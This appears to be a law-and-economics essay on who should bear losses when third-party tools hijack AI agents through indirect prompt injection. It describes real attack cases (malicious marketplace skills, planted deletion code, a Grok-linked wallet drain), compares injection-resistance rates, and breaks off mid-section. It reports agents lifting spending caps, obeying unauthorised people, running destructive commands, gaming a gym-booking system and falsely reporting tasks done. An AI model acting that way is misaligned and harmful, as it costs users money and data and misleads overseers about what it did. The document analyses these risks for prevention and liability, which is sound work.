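# Who should bear the loss when a third-party tool hijacks a user's AI agent

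## How a third-party tool takes over an agent, and who is involved

An AI agent is software that carries out tasks for a person by using other software. It can search the web, fill in forms, send email and pay for things. A thief can sometimes steal the person's money or data by planting instructions in material the agent reads while it works, so that the agent buys something for the thief or sends the thief a private file. The victim can seldom recover the money from the thief. That leaves the victim and several businesses (those that trained the AI, built the product, listed the planted material or processed the payment) to dispute who bears the loss. The law has only begun to settle this question.

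### What an agent is and how it calls a tool

An AI agent is built around a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that responds to text with text. The model can write a travel itinerary by itself, but it needs other software to book the flight. Riedl and Desai, in *AI Agents and the Law*, describe a loop in which the system observes its surroundings, acts on them to pursue an objective, and then observes what has changed. Consumers already use agents for errands. Yang, in *Why Shopping Agents Are a Security and Payments Headache*, describes a venture capitalist who asked Instinct, a consumer agent, to look up hotels on Booking.com. Instinct also offered to fill in the booking form.

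A tool is an outside service or piece of software that an agent can call, such as a weather feed or a price comparison. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, created the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools. In MCP, the program that offers the tools is called a server, whether it runs on the user's own computer or remotely.

Model Context Protocol (2026) describes the exchange in its official overview. The agent's software first requests a list of tools from each connected server. Each entry has a name, a description of what the tool does and when to use it, and a specification of the inputs it needs. The software merges the lists into one registry and gives the model access to it. When the model's output names a tool, the software intercepts that output, sends the request to the right server, and adds the response to the conversation for the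 model to read, and then the process repeats.

Whoever writes a tool can show the model text through the tool's description and through every result it returns. Both can change. A server can change its tools while an agent is connected, and MCP includes a notification for this, after which the agent normally fetches the new list. A description may therefore change after someone has checked it. MCP covers only the exchange of messages, and the company that built the agent decides what the agent does with them.

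### Why the model cannot tell an order from reading matter

Database engineers have dealt with a similar-looking problem, SQL injection, for nearly thirty years. An attacker types a database command into an ordinary web form, and the database runs it. Engineers prevent this by sending commands and data separately, so that the database can never run the data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent fix. A model receives the vendor's standing rules, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one run of text, and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all of it. Nothing inside the model marks which parts are instructions and which are data. In his example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs. A candidate can hide a line of self-recommendation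 in their CV, and the model may act on it.

Security researchers call this technique indirect prompt injection. An outsider places instructions in something the agent reads, and the agent is hijacked if those instructions make it act against its user. Training and filtering make these attacks less likely to succeed but don't stop them all, as vendors admit. LLRX, a journal for legal professionals, quotes Anthropic's warning that even with its safeguards "the chances of an attack are still non-zero".

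David C prefers to think of the model as a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that can be tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. On that view, the damage depends on which privileges the agent has. An agent that can only read can at worst mislead its user, but one with a payment card can also spend money.

Two recent studies suggest that the weakness is common. According to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026), researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tested ten leading models, and nine bypassed policies the user had set and lifted the spending cap. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks probing agents that had their own email accounts, chat access and file storage. Some of the agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information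 and ran destructive commands. Those agents had unrestricted access to the machines they ran on, so a consumer product with tighter permissions should fare better. The spending-cap result is harder to discount, because a careful shopper would set a cap.

### Three kinds of hijack

Which honest parties could be held responsible for a hijack depends on who wrote the hostile text and how it reached the agent.

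Sometimes the tool is malicious from the start. OpenClaw is an agent that people run on their own computers, and it accepts add-ons called skills, which are small packages of written instructions that may include scripts. Most users find skills on a public marketplace called ClawHub (VirusTotal, 2026). Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied ClawHub from February to May 2026 and found five malicious skills that the marketplace had not blocked, even though it had added automated scanning by then. One posed as a financial adviser that compared banks, brokerages and crypto exchanges. Every time an agent used it, the skill had the agent fetch a list of about sixty products from an outside server and recommend them only through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time after the user installed the skill.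 Another skill had agents pool their owners' cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet.

In this kind of case there is no honest toolmaker to sue, so the marketplace comes under more scrutiny. Many marketplaces do little checking. *Welcome to the Jungle* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the security firm OX indexed 15,465 public MCP servers and found no marketplace vetting.

Some hostile tools do harm through their own code, without using text to sway the agent. Postmark, an email delivery company, warned of an impostor package that used its name, worked normally for fifteen versions, and then began copying users' emails to an outside server. According to the dates in ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), those fifteen versions were released over two days. In December 2026 The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude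 and Cursor Users* (2026) described fake crypto-exchange tools that launch malware before the agent makes any calls. Strictly, these are not hijacks, but the questions about who should pay are much the same.

A second possibility is that an intruder alters an honest company's software. This happened in July 2025 to Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant from Amazon's cloud division, AWS. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), an outsider used an access token with excessive permissions to add code to the product's public repository, and the release process automatically shipped that code to customers. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) reported that the code contained an instruction for the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. A syntax error kept the code from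 running, and AWS found no changes to any customer's systems.

That case was simpler than most because Amazon was both the toolmaker and the agent vendor, which will usually be separate companies. Either way, the victim of a compromised tool can turn to an identifiable company that has money and made a specific mistake. More recent cases fit this pattern, although the intruders attacked the software directly and didn't need to fool a model. The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026) describes an official extension that gave intruders lasting access to users' machines until a clean version replaced it. At the German web host Mittwald, an attacker used a flaw in the company's MCP server to read customers' session tokens, which keep a person logged in. The attacker then compromised 56 customer projects, according to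 *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026).

A user has little chance of noticing such a change. Cautious administrators "pin" a tool, or lock it to a version they have approved. But Zorz (2026), in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, reported that pinned servers silently pulled in new outside code in tests by the security firm Corelight.

In the remaining kind of takeover, the agent is hijacked by something a stranger wrote on a legitimate site. On 4 May 2026, someone posted a disguised message on the social network X. Grok, the chatbot of the AI company xAI, responded to it, and Bankrbot, an agent that handles cryptocurrency wallets, treated Grok's response as an order to pay. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts the value of the tokens that left the wallet at $150,000 to $200,000. According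 to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, the founder of Bankr, the company behind Bankrbot, said that nobody at xAI administered the wallet and that only Grok's X account controlled it. Anyone who could get Grok to post the right words could therefore move the money. X only published what a user wrote, as social networks do. The weakness was in how xAI's and Bankr's systems worked together, and the AI Incident Database names both companies among the alleged developers.

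### Agents that go wrong with no help from outside

Agents also lose money without being hijacked. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs. In August 2026 an Australian asked OpenClaw, running on a Claude model, to book him a gym class. The agent found a flaw in the booking software, reserved classes months earlier than the gym allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. Sharma (2026) notes in *AI agent hacks gym booking system* that the user had never asked for this. ASD (2026), the Australian government's cyber security agency, linked the incident to specification gaming, in which a system meets a goal as literally stated but in a way its user would have rejected.

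No outsider wrote any instruction in those cases, so they are not hijacks. The legal difference is that a hijack, unlike a plain error, involves a criminal, and each business can say that the criminal caused the loss and its own product did not.

A hijack is not always easy to distinguish from an agent's own error. In February 2026 a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde read a stranger's plea for a small donation on social media and sent the stranger everything it held. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) values the holdings at $441,000, while Live Bitcoin News' *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet* gives $250,000. As in the Grok case, a stranger's words set off the loss, but this stranger had asked for much less than the bot sent, so the transfer was an error. If the post had been written to produce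 the larger transfer, it would count as a hijack, but the payment record would look the same.

### Ana's headphones

One hypothetical case can show how the legal rules treat these distinctions. Ana asks her shopping agent, which has her payment card stored, to find and buy a pair of headphones. The agent calls a price-comparison tool listed on a marketplace. The tool returns some prices, along with instructions for the model that are hidden from Ana. The agent then buys $1,000 of gift cards and sends them to a stranger.

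Ana may well find out about this from her card statement. The agent's own report is weak evidence of what it did, since Shapira and colleagues saw several agents report a task as complete when the state of the system showed otherwise.

In the simplest case, the stranger wrote the tool. In a second, an honest company wrote it, but an intruder altered it last week. In a third, the tool is sound but passed along a product listing in which a seller had planted the text. Ana loses $1,000 in each case and does nothing differently, but the people she could plausibly blame change.

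### Who is involved, and what each of them controls

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* lists four parties who might share responsibility: a model maker, a cloud provider, a company that customised and deployed the agent, and the user. A hijack through a tool also involves the toolmaker, the site where the agent found the tool, and the firm that processed the payment.

| Party | Controls | Sees | Earns |
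|---|---|---|---|
| User (Ana) | Which agent to use, which accounts and cards to connect, what to approve | Her own request and the outcome; seldom the text between tool and model | Nothing; she saves time |
| Model developer, which trains the language model | How readily the model follows planted text | The text sent to its service, if it hosts the model; nothing if the vendor runs a downloaded copy | Usage fees or subscriptions |
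| Agent vendor, which builds the model into a product | Permissions, tool connections, confirmation screens | Potentially the whole session, from request to purchase | Subscriptions, sometimes commissions from sellers |
| Toolmaker | The tool's code, description and replies | The queries that agents send it | Fees, advertising or referral income |
| Tool-exposing site (a website, marketplace or registry through which a tool or its content reaches the agent) | What it lists, screens and removes | Listings and publisher accounts, but not what happens in Ana's session | Fees or traffic; some registries charge nothing |
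| Bank or card issuer | Whether the payment goes through | Amount, merchant and time | Transaction fees and interest |

One company can appear in several rows. For example, a firm that trains its own model and sells an agent built on it is both model developer and agent vendor. The shop that sold the gift cards was paid but is not listed.

The vendor can see more than anyone else involved. Its software carries messages in both directions between the model and the tool, so the planted text coming in and the purchase order going out both pass through code the vendor wrote. The bank sees only a known customer's card, a real merchant, and an amount that people do spend on gift cards.

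A vendor's interests can also conflict with its user's. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for under $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and picks the $450 one because the vendor has a deal with that seller. This is disloyalty rather than a hijack, since the vendor is not an outsider, but a vendor paid by sellers has a reason to connect the agent to more of them than it would if it considered only safety.

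The AI agent is not in the table because it has no money and no legal standing. A human agent who exceeds his authority can face financial or criminal penalties, as Riedl and Desai point out, but software cannot.

In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, Burgess (2026) divides the parties in a similar way and proposes that each one is responsible for what it chooses to accept from the one before it. The model doesn't have to respond to a prompt, the agent doesn't have to act on the model's reply, and the agent must reject deceptive output from a tool. The user bears final responsibility for using the whole chain. This rule helps identify where someone could have refused, but it is hard to apply to Ana's loss because it treats accepting something as a choice, and Ana never saw the text that caused the damage.

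### Why the thief seldom pays

Whoever planted the instructions committed a fraud and, on any theory of fault, owes Ana $1,000, but she would have trouble collecting it. Publishing a tool requires little more than an account, and ThaiCERT could identify the publisher of the fake Postmark package only by an online handle. When Unit 42 reported its five skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts, which helps protect later users but did not refund anyone. A server from the first wave of ClawHub attacks was still in use more than three months after researchers exposed it.

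The Grok thief's X account went offline within minutes, according to Live Bitcoin News, but Bankr says about 80 per cent of the money came back, with the rest in dispute. This is the only substantial recovery among these incidents, and it involved a six-figure sum on a public ledger where anyone can watch tokens move. Ana's gift cards leave no such trail, and anyone who holds the codes can spend or resell them quickly. Even if the police found the thief, he might live abroad or own nothing that a court could seize (lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof), and a private search would soon cost more than the $1,000 at stake.

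Attackers can succeed even if nearly every attempt fails. LLRX calculates that an attack with a one in 10,000 chance of success has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 10,000 independent attempts (1 − 0.9999^10,000). Nobody seems to have published figures on how often the victims of hijacked agents recover their money from the attacker, so the view that they rarely do rests on a few incidents and on the reasoning that a small sum is usually not worth the expense of pursuing.

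## The cheapest cost avoider test

The thief is usually out of reach, so an honest party has to bear Ana's $1,000 loss, and shifting it to another party doesn't reduce it. But the choice of who bears it can affect how many hijacks happen in the future, because a company that expects to pay for them has a reason to prevent them. Guido Calabresi, a law professor at Yale, built a theory of accident law on this idea in his book *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). The federal judge Richard Posner (2005), in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*, called the book a classic but rejected its attack on negligence law.

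### Counting both kinds of cost

Calabresi treated it as axiomatic that accident law exists mainly to "reduce the sum of the costs of accidents and the costs of avoiding accidents". The sum includes prevention because prevention also costs money. An agent vendor could nearly eliminate hijacked payments by hiring people to approve every purchase, but their wages would probably far exceed the losses from theft. Calabresi called the party that can reduce the total most cheaply the "cheapest cost avoider", and he advised making that party legally responsible.

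He also counted the cost of running the system, including the cost of finding out the facts. That cost matters a great deal for a loss as small as Ana's, because a trial with expert witnesses on model training and payment checks would cost more than $1,000 in its first morning. A rule can help her only if it is cheap to apply, even if that means it gets some cases wrong.

### Ana's case in numbers

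Suppose that 2 per cent of users suffer a hijack each year and that each one loses $1,000. The expected loss is 0.02 × $1,000, or $20 per user per year. Four parties can reduce it, at yearly costs per user that I have invented for illustration. The model developer can halve the risk for $1.20 by training the model to resist planted text. The vendor can cut the risk by 80 per cent for $3 by checking payments before they go out. The site that lists the tool can cut it by 30 per cent for $2 by vetting the tool. Ana can cut it by 40 per cent by reading every approval request properly, which takes $15 worth of her time.

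The effects of the vendor's checks and better training multiply. If the checks let through 20 per cent of hijacks and the training halves that share, 10 per cent get through.

| Who acts | Cost of precautions | Risk cut by | Expected loss left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | 0% | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| Developer | $1.20 | 50% | $10.00 | $11.20 |
| Vendor | $3.00 | 80% | $4.00 | $7.00 |
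| Site | $2.00 | 30% | $14.00 | $16.00 |
| User | $15.00 | 40% | $12.00 | $27.00 |
| Vendor and developer | $4.20 | 90% | $2.00 | $6.20 |
| Vendor, developer and site | $6.20 | 93% | $1.40 | $7.60 |
| Vendor, developer and user | $19.20 | 94% | $1.20 | $20.40 |
| All four | $21.20 | 95.8% | $0.84 | $22.04 |

If only one party acts, it should be the vendor, for a total cost of $7. The developer's precaution is cheaper but leaves $10 of losses. The total cost is lowest, at $6.20, when the vendor and the developer both act. Adding the site to those two costs $2 and saves 60 cents. Adding Ana costs $15 and saves 80 cents, and having her act alone is worse than doing nothing.

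These results depend on how much a hijack costs. At the same 2 per cent risk, vetting by the site pays for itself once a hijack costs more than about $3,300, and Ana's reading the approvals pays for itself once a hijack costs nearly $27,000. Someone who gives an agent access to a business bank account should therefore probably read the approvals.

The multiplication also assumes that the defences fail independently. If the vendor's payment check is itself a language model from the same developer, one cleverly worded attack may get past both the check and the developer's training. The training costs $1.20 and the vendor's check leaves $4 of loss, so the training is worth adding only if it prevents at least 30 per cent of that remaining loss.

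### Due care and the Hand formula

In negligence cases, courts usually decide whether a particular party took due care, not how to minimise total costs. The best-known formula for due care comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In New York harbour in January 1944, men from a tug adjusted a barge's mooring lines badly. The barge drifted off, struck a tanker's propeller and sank with its cargo of flour. The tug and another boat had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had gone ashore the day before and nobody was on board to notice the leak.

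Hand reasoned that an owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss if it happens (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is careless if it skips a precaution for which

B < P × L

He held that the company should have kept someone on board during working hours, because the harbour was busy and the winter days were short.

A court should compare the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it prevents, which is less than P × L when the precaution only reduces the risk. For Ana, P × L is $20, but reading approvals prevents only 40 per cent of that, or $8. The burden of reading them is $15, and nobody should have to spend that to save $8. A court that compared the $15 with the full $20 would wrongly call her careless. In the barge case, the full P × L was the right figure because an attendant on board would have prevented the sinking altogether.

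The loss a precaution prevents depends on what the other parties do. Vetting by the site saves $6 if nobody else takes precautions, so a site that skipped it would be careless. Once the vendor and the developer have taken their precautions, the same vetting saves only 60 cents, and skipping it is sensible. A court must therefore decide what the site was entitled to expect from the vendor and the developer before it can apply the formula to the site.

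### Leaving the calculation to someone else

All this is hard for a judge to do. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed a way to avoid it in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972). Under their test, the court places the loss on the party best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the answer. The court doesn't have to decide whether a precaution was worth its cost, because that party can decide for itself. If it finds that prevention costs more than it saves, it will pay for the accidents instead, which is also the cheapest outcome for society.

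Calabresi and Hirschoff compared their approach with another scholar's argument that hospitals and blood banks should be strictly liable when a transfusion gives a patient hepatitis. Ana's position is somewhat like the patient's, since the vendor can see what happens in her session and she mostly can't. The vendor can also count hijacks across all its users and test whether a new check reduces them. A court can recognise this without knowing whether the check costs $3 or $5.

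The test still requires some comparison of the parties. *A Simple Model of Efficient Tort Liability Rules* (Feldman and Frost, 1998) shows this with a model in which either the injurer or the victim can prevent an accident outright. Suppose the expected loss is $100, and the injurer could prevent it for $30 and the victim for $25. Under a plain negligence rule, the injurer would be liable for not preventing it, because $30 is less than $100. The victim knows this and does nothing, so the injurer spends $30 to prevent an accident the victim could have prevented for $25.

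Calabresi and Hirschoff's test, as Feldman and Frost formalise it, reverses the Hand formula: the injurer pays unless prevention would have been worthwhile for the victim. This gives the right result in this example, but it fails if the two costs are swapped, because the victim then spends $30 on prevention when the injurer could have spent $25. Feldman and Frost correct this by comparing the two costs whenever each party could have prevented the accident for less than the expected loss, and making the party with the lower cost pay.

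### Care on both sides, and how much people use the agent

Economists wanted to know whether ordinary legal rules would lead people to the cheapest total without anyone calculating it for them. Brown (1973), in *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability*, provided the first formal model. Suppose the vendor spends x on care and the user spends y. The total to minimise is

x + y + p(x, y) × L

where p is the probability of a hijack given what both of them spend. Now suppose courts hold the vendor to the level of x that minimises this sum. If the vendor spends less, it pays for every hijack, and if it spends that amount, it pays for none, so it spends that amount. The user then bears whatever losses remain, and weighs her own precautions against them.

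With Ana's numbers, and leaving out the developer, a vendor that skips the checks owes $20 per user under a negligence rule, so it spends the $3 on them. That leaves Ana with $4 of expected loss. Reading every approval would save her $1.60 but cost her $15, so she rightly doesn't. The rule leads both the vendor and Ana to the cheapest result, provided the court knows the right standard.

Losses depend on how much of a risky activity people do, as well as how carefully they do it. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, called this amount the activity level. A careful driver who is liable only for negligence will still go for a drive on a whim, because he doesn't pay for the accidents that careful drivers have. Similarly, if a seller is liable only for negligence and has taken due care, the product's price doesn't include the losses that remain, and people may buy too much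 of it.

If an agent is worth $5 a year to a user after all costs other than hijacking, whether she subscribes can depend on the liability rule. When the vendor and the developer both take care, their precautions add $4.20 to the price, and $2 of expected loss remains. Under a negligence rule, the user bears that $2. If she overlooks it, she will subscribe and bear $6.20 in costs for a $5 benefit. Under strict liability, where the seller pays for the loss whether or not it was careless, the price rises by the full $6.20 and she doesn't subscribe. Gabriel Weil's *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* also criticises the Hand formula, and the $2 left with the user under negligence is an example of the externalized risk in its title.

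Whether people really do overlook it turns out to matter a lot. Shavell worked out which rules lead to the lowest total when the victims are the seller's own customers and can take precautions themselves. For a service, the results are:

| What customers know about the risk | Strict liability, unless the customer was careless | Negligence | No liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each seller's own risk | Efficient | Efficient | Efficient |
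| Only the average risk | Efficient | Efficient | Inefficient |
| They misjudge even the average | Efficient | Inefficient | Inefficient |

Users of agents don't seem to belong in the top row. Ana can learn from a general warning like Anthropic's that agents carry some risk, but it doesn't help her choose between two vendors. In this model, leaving the loss with her fails. A negligence rule is good enough if she has a fair idea of the average risk, but if she has no idea, only strict liability works.

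Shavell also concluded from the middle row that, on his assumptions, courts should not let a seller defend itself by arguing that the customer accepted the risk. Even when customers know the average risk and buy anyway, sellers have no reason to take care. A vendor that points to its own warning is making much the same argument.

Durable goods such as lawn mowers complicate this, because the owner also decides how often to use them. If the manufacturer pays for accidents, the owner has no reason to mow less. An agent on a flat monthly subscription is more like a mower than a restaurant meal. Shavell found that no rule is fully efficient for durables whose buyers misjudge the risk. The inefficiency is probably minor here. If Ana gives her agent a hundred errands a year, the $2 of remaining loss is two cents an errand, and having to pay that would hardly change her habits.

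A bigger worry about negligence is that, as Shavell pointed out, a firm will do too little safety research if courts leave it out of the standard of due care. Nobody has a complete fix for planted instructions, so research may be worth more than any of the precautions in Ana's table. A developer that pays for every hijack has much more reason to look for a better defence than one that only has to match current good practice.

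All of these models assume that companies respond rationally to liability, and Shavell's also assumes that the courts cost nothing to run. Posner cites a small body of research, much of it on motorists, which suggests that liability for negligence reduces accidents, partly by raising insurance premiums. He is less sure about workplaces, where it is unclear whether replacing negligence suits with automatic compensation systematically changed the number of accidents.

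### Why Ana can't fix a bad rule by bargaining

The choice of who is liable may not matter much if the parties can make a deal. *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) gives the example of a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbour's crops. Adding a third steer destroys another $3 worth of crops. If the rancher is liable, he pays $3 in damages. If he isn't, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to do without the steer, and he gives up that money by keeping it. The steer costs him $3 either way, so he ends up with the same number of cattle, and the rule only affects whether he or the farmer is richer.

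Ana could in principle make the same kind of deal. Suppose the law leaves hijack losses with her. Payment checks would save her $16 a year and cost the vendor $3, so both would be better off if she paid the vendor any amount in between, and the vendor would run the checks without being liable for the losses.

But the argument works only if bargaining is free, which Coase called a "very unrealistic assumption". People have to find each other, negotiate, write a contract and make sure it is carried out. When those steps cost more than the deal is worth, the parties are left with whatever the law first assigned them.

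The last step is the hard one for Ana. She could pay $3 extra for an agent with payment checks, but she can't see whether the checks run or whether they stop anything. Shavell describes the same problem with restaurants and food poisoning. If diners can't tell which kitchens are clean, a restaurant that spends money on hygiene can't charge more for its meals, and it loses customers to cheaper restaurants that don't. A vendor that spends $3 on checks has the same trouble competing with one that spends nothing and claims to be just as safe. So if the law puts the loss on users, it will probably stay with them, and vendors won't build the checks.

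Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, doubts more generally that bargaining is reliable here. He notes that experiments have not confirmed Coase's prediction well, and that the unpredictability of AI systems also makes bargaining harder. He is more hopeful about deals between the companies that supply an agent, and thinks these companies can often count as a single party because they can make such deals. He may be too hopeful about some pairs of companies, but a vendor can at least test a developer's model before buying it, which Ana can't.

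### When more than one party should act

In Ana's case, the total cost is lowest when both the vendor and the developer act, so looking for a single avoider may seem odd. Feldman and Frost distinguish "alternative care", where one party's precaution is enough, from "joint care", where both should do something. Hijacking looks like joint care. Posner complained that Calabresi treated accident suits as if they had only two sides. He pointed out that someone hit by a drunk driver with defective tyres will sue both the driver and the tyre manufacturer. Herbosch likewise wants a rule that gives every party in an agent's supply chain a reason to be careful.

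Calabresi and Melamed (1972) argue in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* that when it is uncertain who the cheapest avoider is, the cost should fall on whoever can most cheaply correct any mistake by paying the right party to act. They were writing about uncertainty, but the same reasoning covers a case where two parties should act and only one of them is liable.

Suppose the law makes the vendor bear the loss. Per user, the vendor spends $3 on checks and still expects to pay out $4. Better training would save the vendor $2 and cost the developer $1.20, so the vendor could pay the developer to do it, and the total would fall from $7 to $6.20. The vendor wouldn't pay the site to vet tools, since that would cost $2 and save only 60 cents. A company that both trains the model and sells the agent doesn't need a deal. Coase made this point about firms in general, where a manager's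 decision replaces a bargain.

The developer could bear the loss instead and pay vendors to run payment checks. It would then have to negotiate a contract with every vendor that uses its model and make sure each one keeps its checks running, which seems like much more work.

Deals between vendors and developers can also fail. Better training benefits every vendor that uses the model, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay for it. A small vendor also has little influence over a large developer. Competition helps somewhat, because vendors that pay for hijacks will prefer models that resist them. Without a deal, the total is $7 instead of $6.20, so charging the vendor alone still saves $13 of the possible $13.80.

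That reassuring result depends heavily on the assumption that payment checks stop 80 per cent of hijacks. If they stopped only half, the total would be $13 with the vendor acting alone, $11.20 with the developer acting alone, and $9.20 with both acting. The developer would then be the cheapest single avoider, and a failed deal would cost much more than 80 cents.

The law can also make more than one party pay directly. In the barge case, Hand made the barge's owner and the two companies responsible for the tug each bear a third of the loss from the sinking. But a company that expects to pay only part of a loss has less reason to prevent it.

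## What each party can do to prevent a hijack, and what it costs

Ana's table used invented figures, but security testers have measured some of the same precautions on real agents. The measurements are best for model developers, less complete for agent vendors, and sparse for marketplaces and users. Companies publish far more about how well a precaution works than about what it costs them.

### The model developer

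A developer can train its model to carry on with the user's task when something it reads contains a stranger's instructions. This takes many example attacks, both for training and for testing. Some developers automate the search for these attacks, and others rely on people to find them.

The best comparisons between developers come from Gray Swan, a security company that pays outsiders to attack AI agents. Its paper *Your AI agent can be compromised* describes a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes, in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models. An attempt succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and hid it from the user. About 3 per cent succeeded, and the rate for individual models ranged from 0.5 to 8.5 per cent.

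Gray Swan has since worked with British and American government institutes to turn attacks from its competitions into a standard test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, describes a version with 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. The attacks try to make an agent leak private data, destroy files or make a payment the user never intended. Anthropic's July card for Claude Opus 5 includes an earlier version of the test. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

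| Model | Developer | July version | September version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | – | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google | – | 9.2% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% | – |

Gemini 3.7 Flash was the strongest model from any other developer in the September version, and most of the rest scored between 24 and 53 per cent. The rates on a single attempt are much lower, at 0.1 per cent for Fable 5.1, and 3.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol in the July version.

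The risk of a hijack also depends on how the hostile text reaches the agent. No attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded through an ordinary tool call, which is how the planted text reached Ana's agent. When the model used a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, 4.1 per cent of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts. A shopping agent that browses this way is therefore probably more exposed than one that queries a price service.

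Repeated attempts help an attacker, but less than they would if each attempt were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported attack success rates of 4.7 per cent on one attempt, 33.6 per cent within ten and 63 per cent within 100, for a model now several versions old. If the attempts had been independent, the last figure would have been about 99 per cent. Some tasks are harder to hijack than others, so LLRX's calculation for 10,000 independent attempts overstates the danger to any one user. But an attacker who plants one text where thousands of agents will read it needs it to work only occasionally.

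#### Why the figures are hard to compare

Opus 5's figure rose from 2.0 to 4.8 per cent between July and September. Over the same period, the test gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Anthropic changed how it ran its models. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special defences against planted instructions. It tested the others through their public services, which may have had such defences switched on, so the comparison probably favours the competitors, if anything. However, Anthropic chose to publish these figures about its rivals.

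OpenAI's own tests rank its models in the opposite order from Gray Swan's test, which found Sol the most resistant of the three and Luna the least. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average success rates of 3.77 per cent for Sol, 3.32 for Terra and 2.94 for Luna when instructions are hidden in material the agent reads. A vendor choosing between them on safety would therefore choose differently depending on the test. OpenAI also reports a rate of about 0.05 per cent for Sol, but only for attacks that the user types in directly, which have little to do with Ana's case.

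A deeper problem is that a fixed list of attacks becomes outdated. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues designed attacks tailored to twelve published defences, most of which had reported near-zero attack success rates. The tailored attacks broke most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time.

Anthropic's September card gives another example. Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan, improves with practice. Given 200 attempts at each of 40 coding tasks, one version succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 9 per cent of attempts. A version trained for longer succeeded in 57 per cent of attempts against the same model on the same tasks.

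Anthropic considers this test much harsher than real life, because a real attacker doesn't know the target's setup and risks detection with every attempt. I find this less reassuring for a mass-market shopping agent, because a thief can subscribe to the same agent Ana uses and practice attacks on it in private.

The 57 per cent is due to a filter that comes with Fable 5.1. The filter looks for dangerous cybersecurity work and passes those requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack in the harder test went through the older model. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself and resisted the attack each time. So a safeguard against cybersecurity misuse made hijacks more likely, and a vendor that chose Fable 5.1 for its resistance wouldn't always have got it. This should matter less for shopping, since the filter rarely triggers outside coding.

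Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on all its tests of planted instructions. It also found the newer model more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic released another model in November, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). According to VentureBeat, an attacker given 200 attempts at Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, succeeded on screen-based tasks 78.6 per cent of the time. By September, Shade succeeded twice in 2,800 attempts at screen-based tasks against Fable 5.1. The two tests may not match exactly, but this is a big improvement for seven months.

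#### From attack rates to Ana's risk

These percentages describe what happens once an agent reads a hostile text. Nobody seems to know how often that happens, so they don't give Ana's chance of losing money in a year. At 0.1 per cent per reading, her agent would have to read about 20 such texts a year to produce the 2 per cent annual risk assumed earlier. At 3.1 per cent, fewer than one a year would be enough. Most hostile texts that agents encounter are presumably cruder than the ones Gray Swan selected, which would lower the risk.

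The developer pays for training once, however many vendors use the model, but training can also make the model less useful. People often want an agent to follow instructions it finds, such as the steps in a set-up guide or a request in an email from the boss, and a model trained to distrust all of them would be annoying to use. The attack tables don't show this problem because they count only successful attacks, so a model could score well even if it ignored instructions it should follow.

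The developer also knows little about how its model will be used. The model might go into a product that can only read recipes or into one that holds Ana's card. And once a vendor has downloaded a copy, the developer can't update that copy.

### The agent vendor

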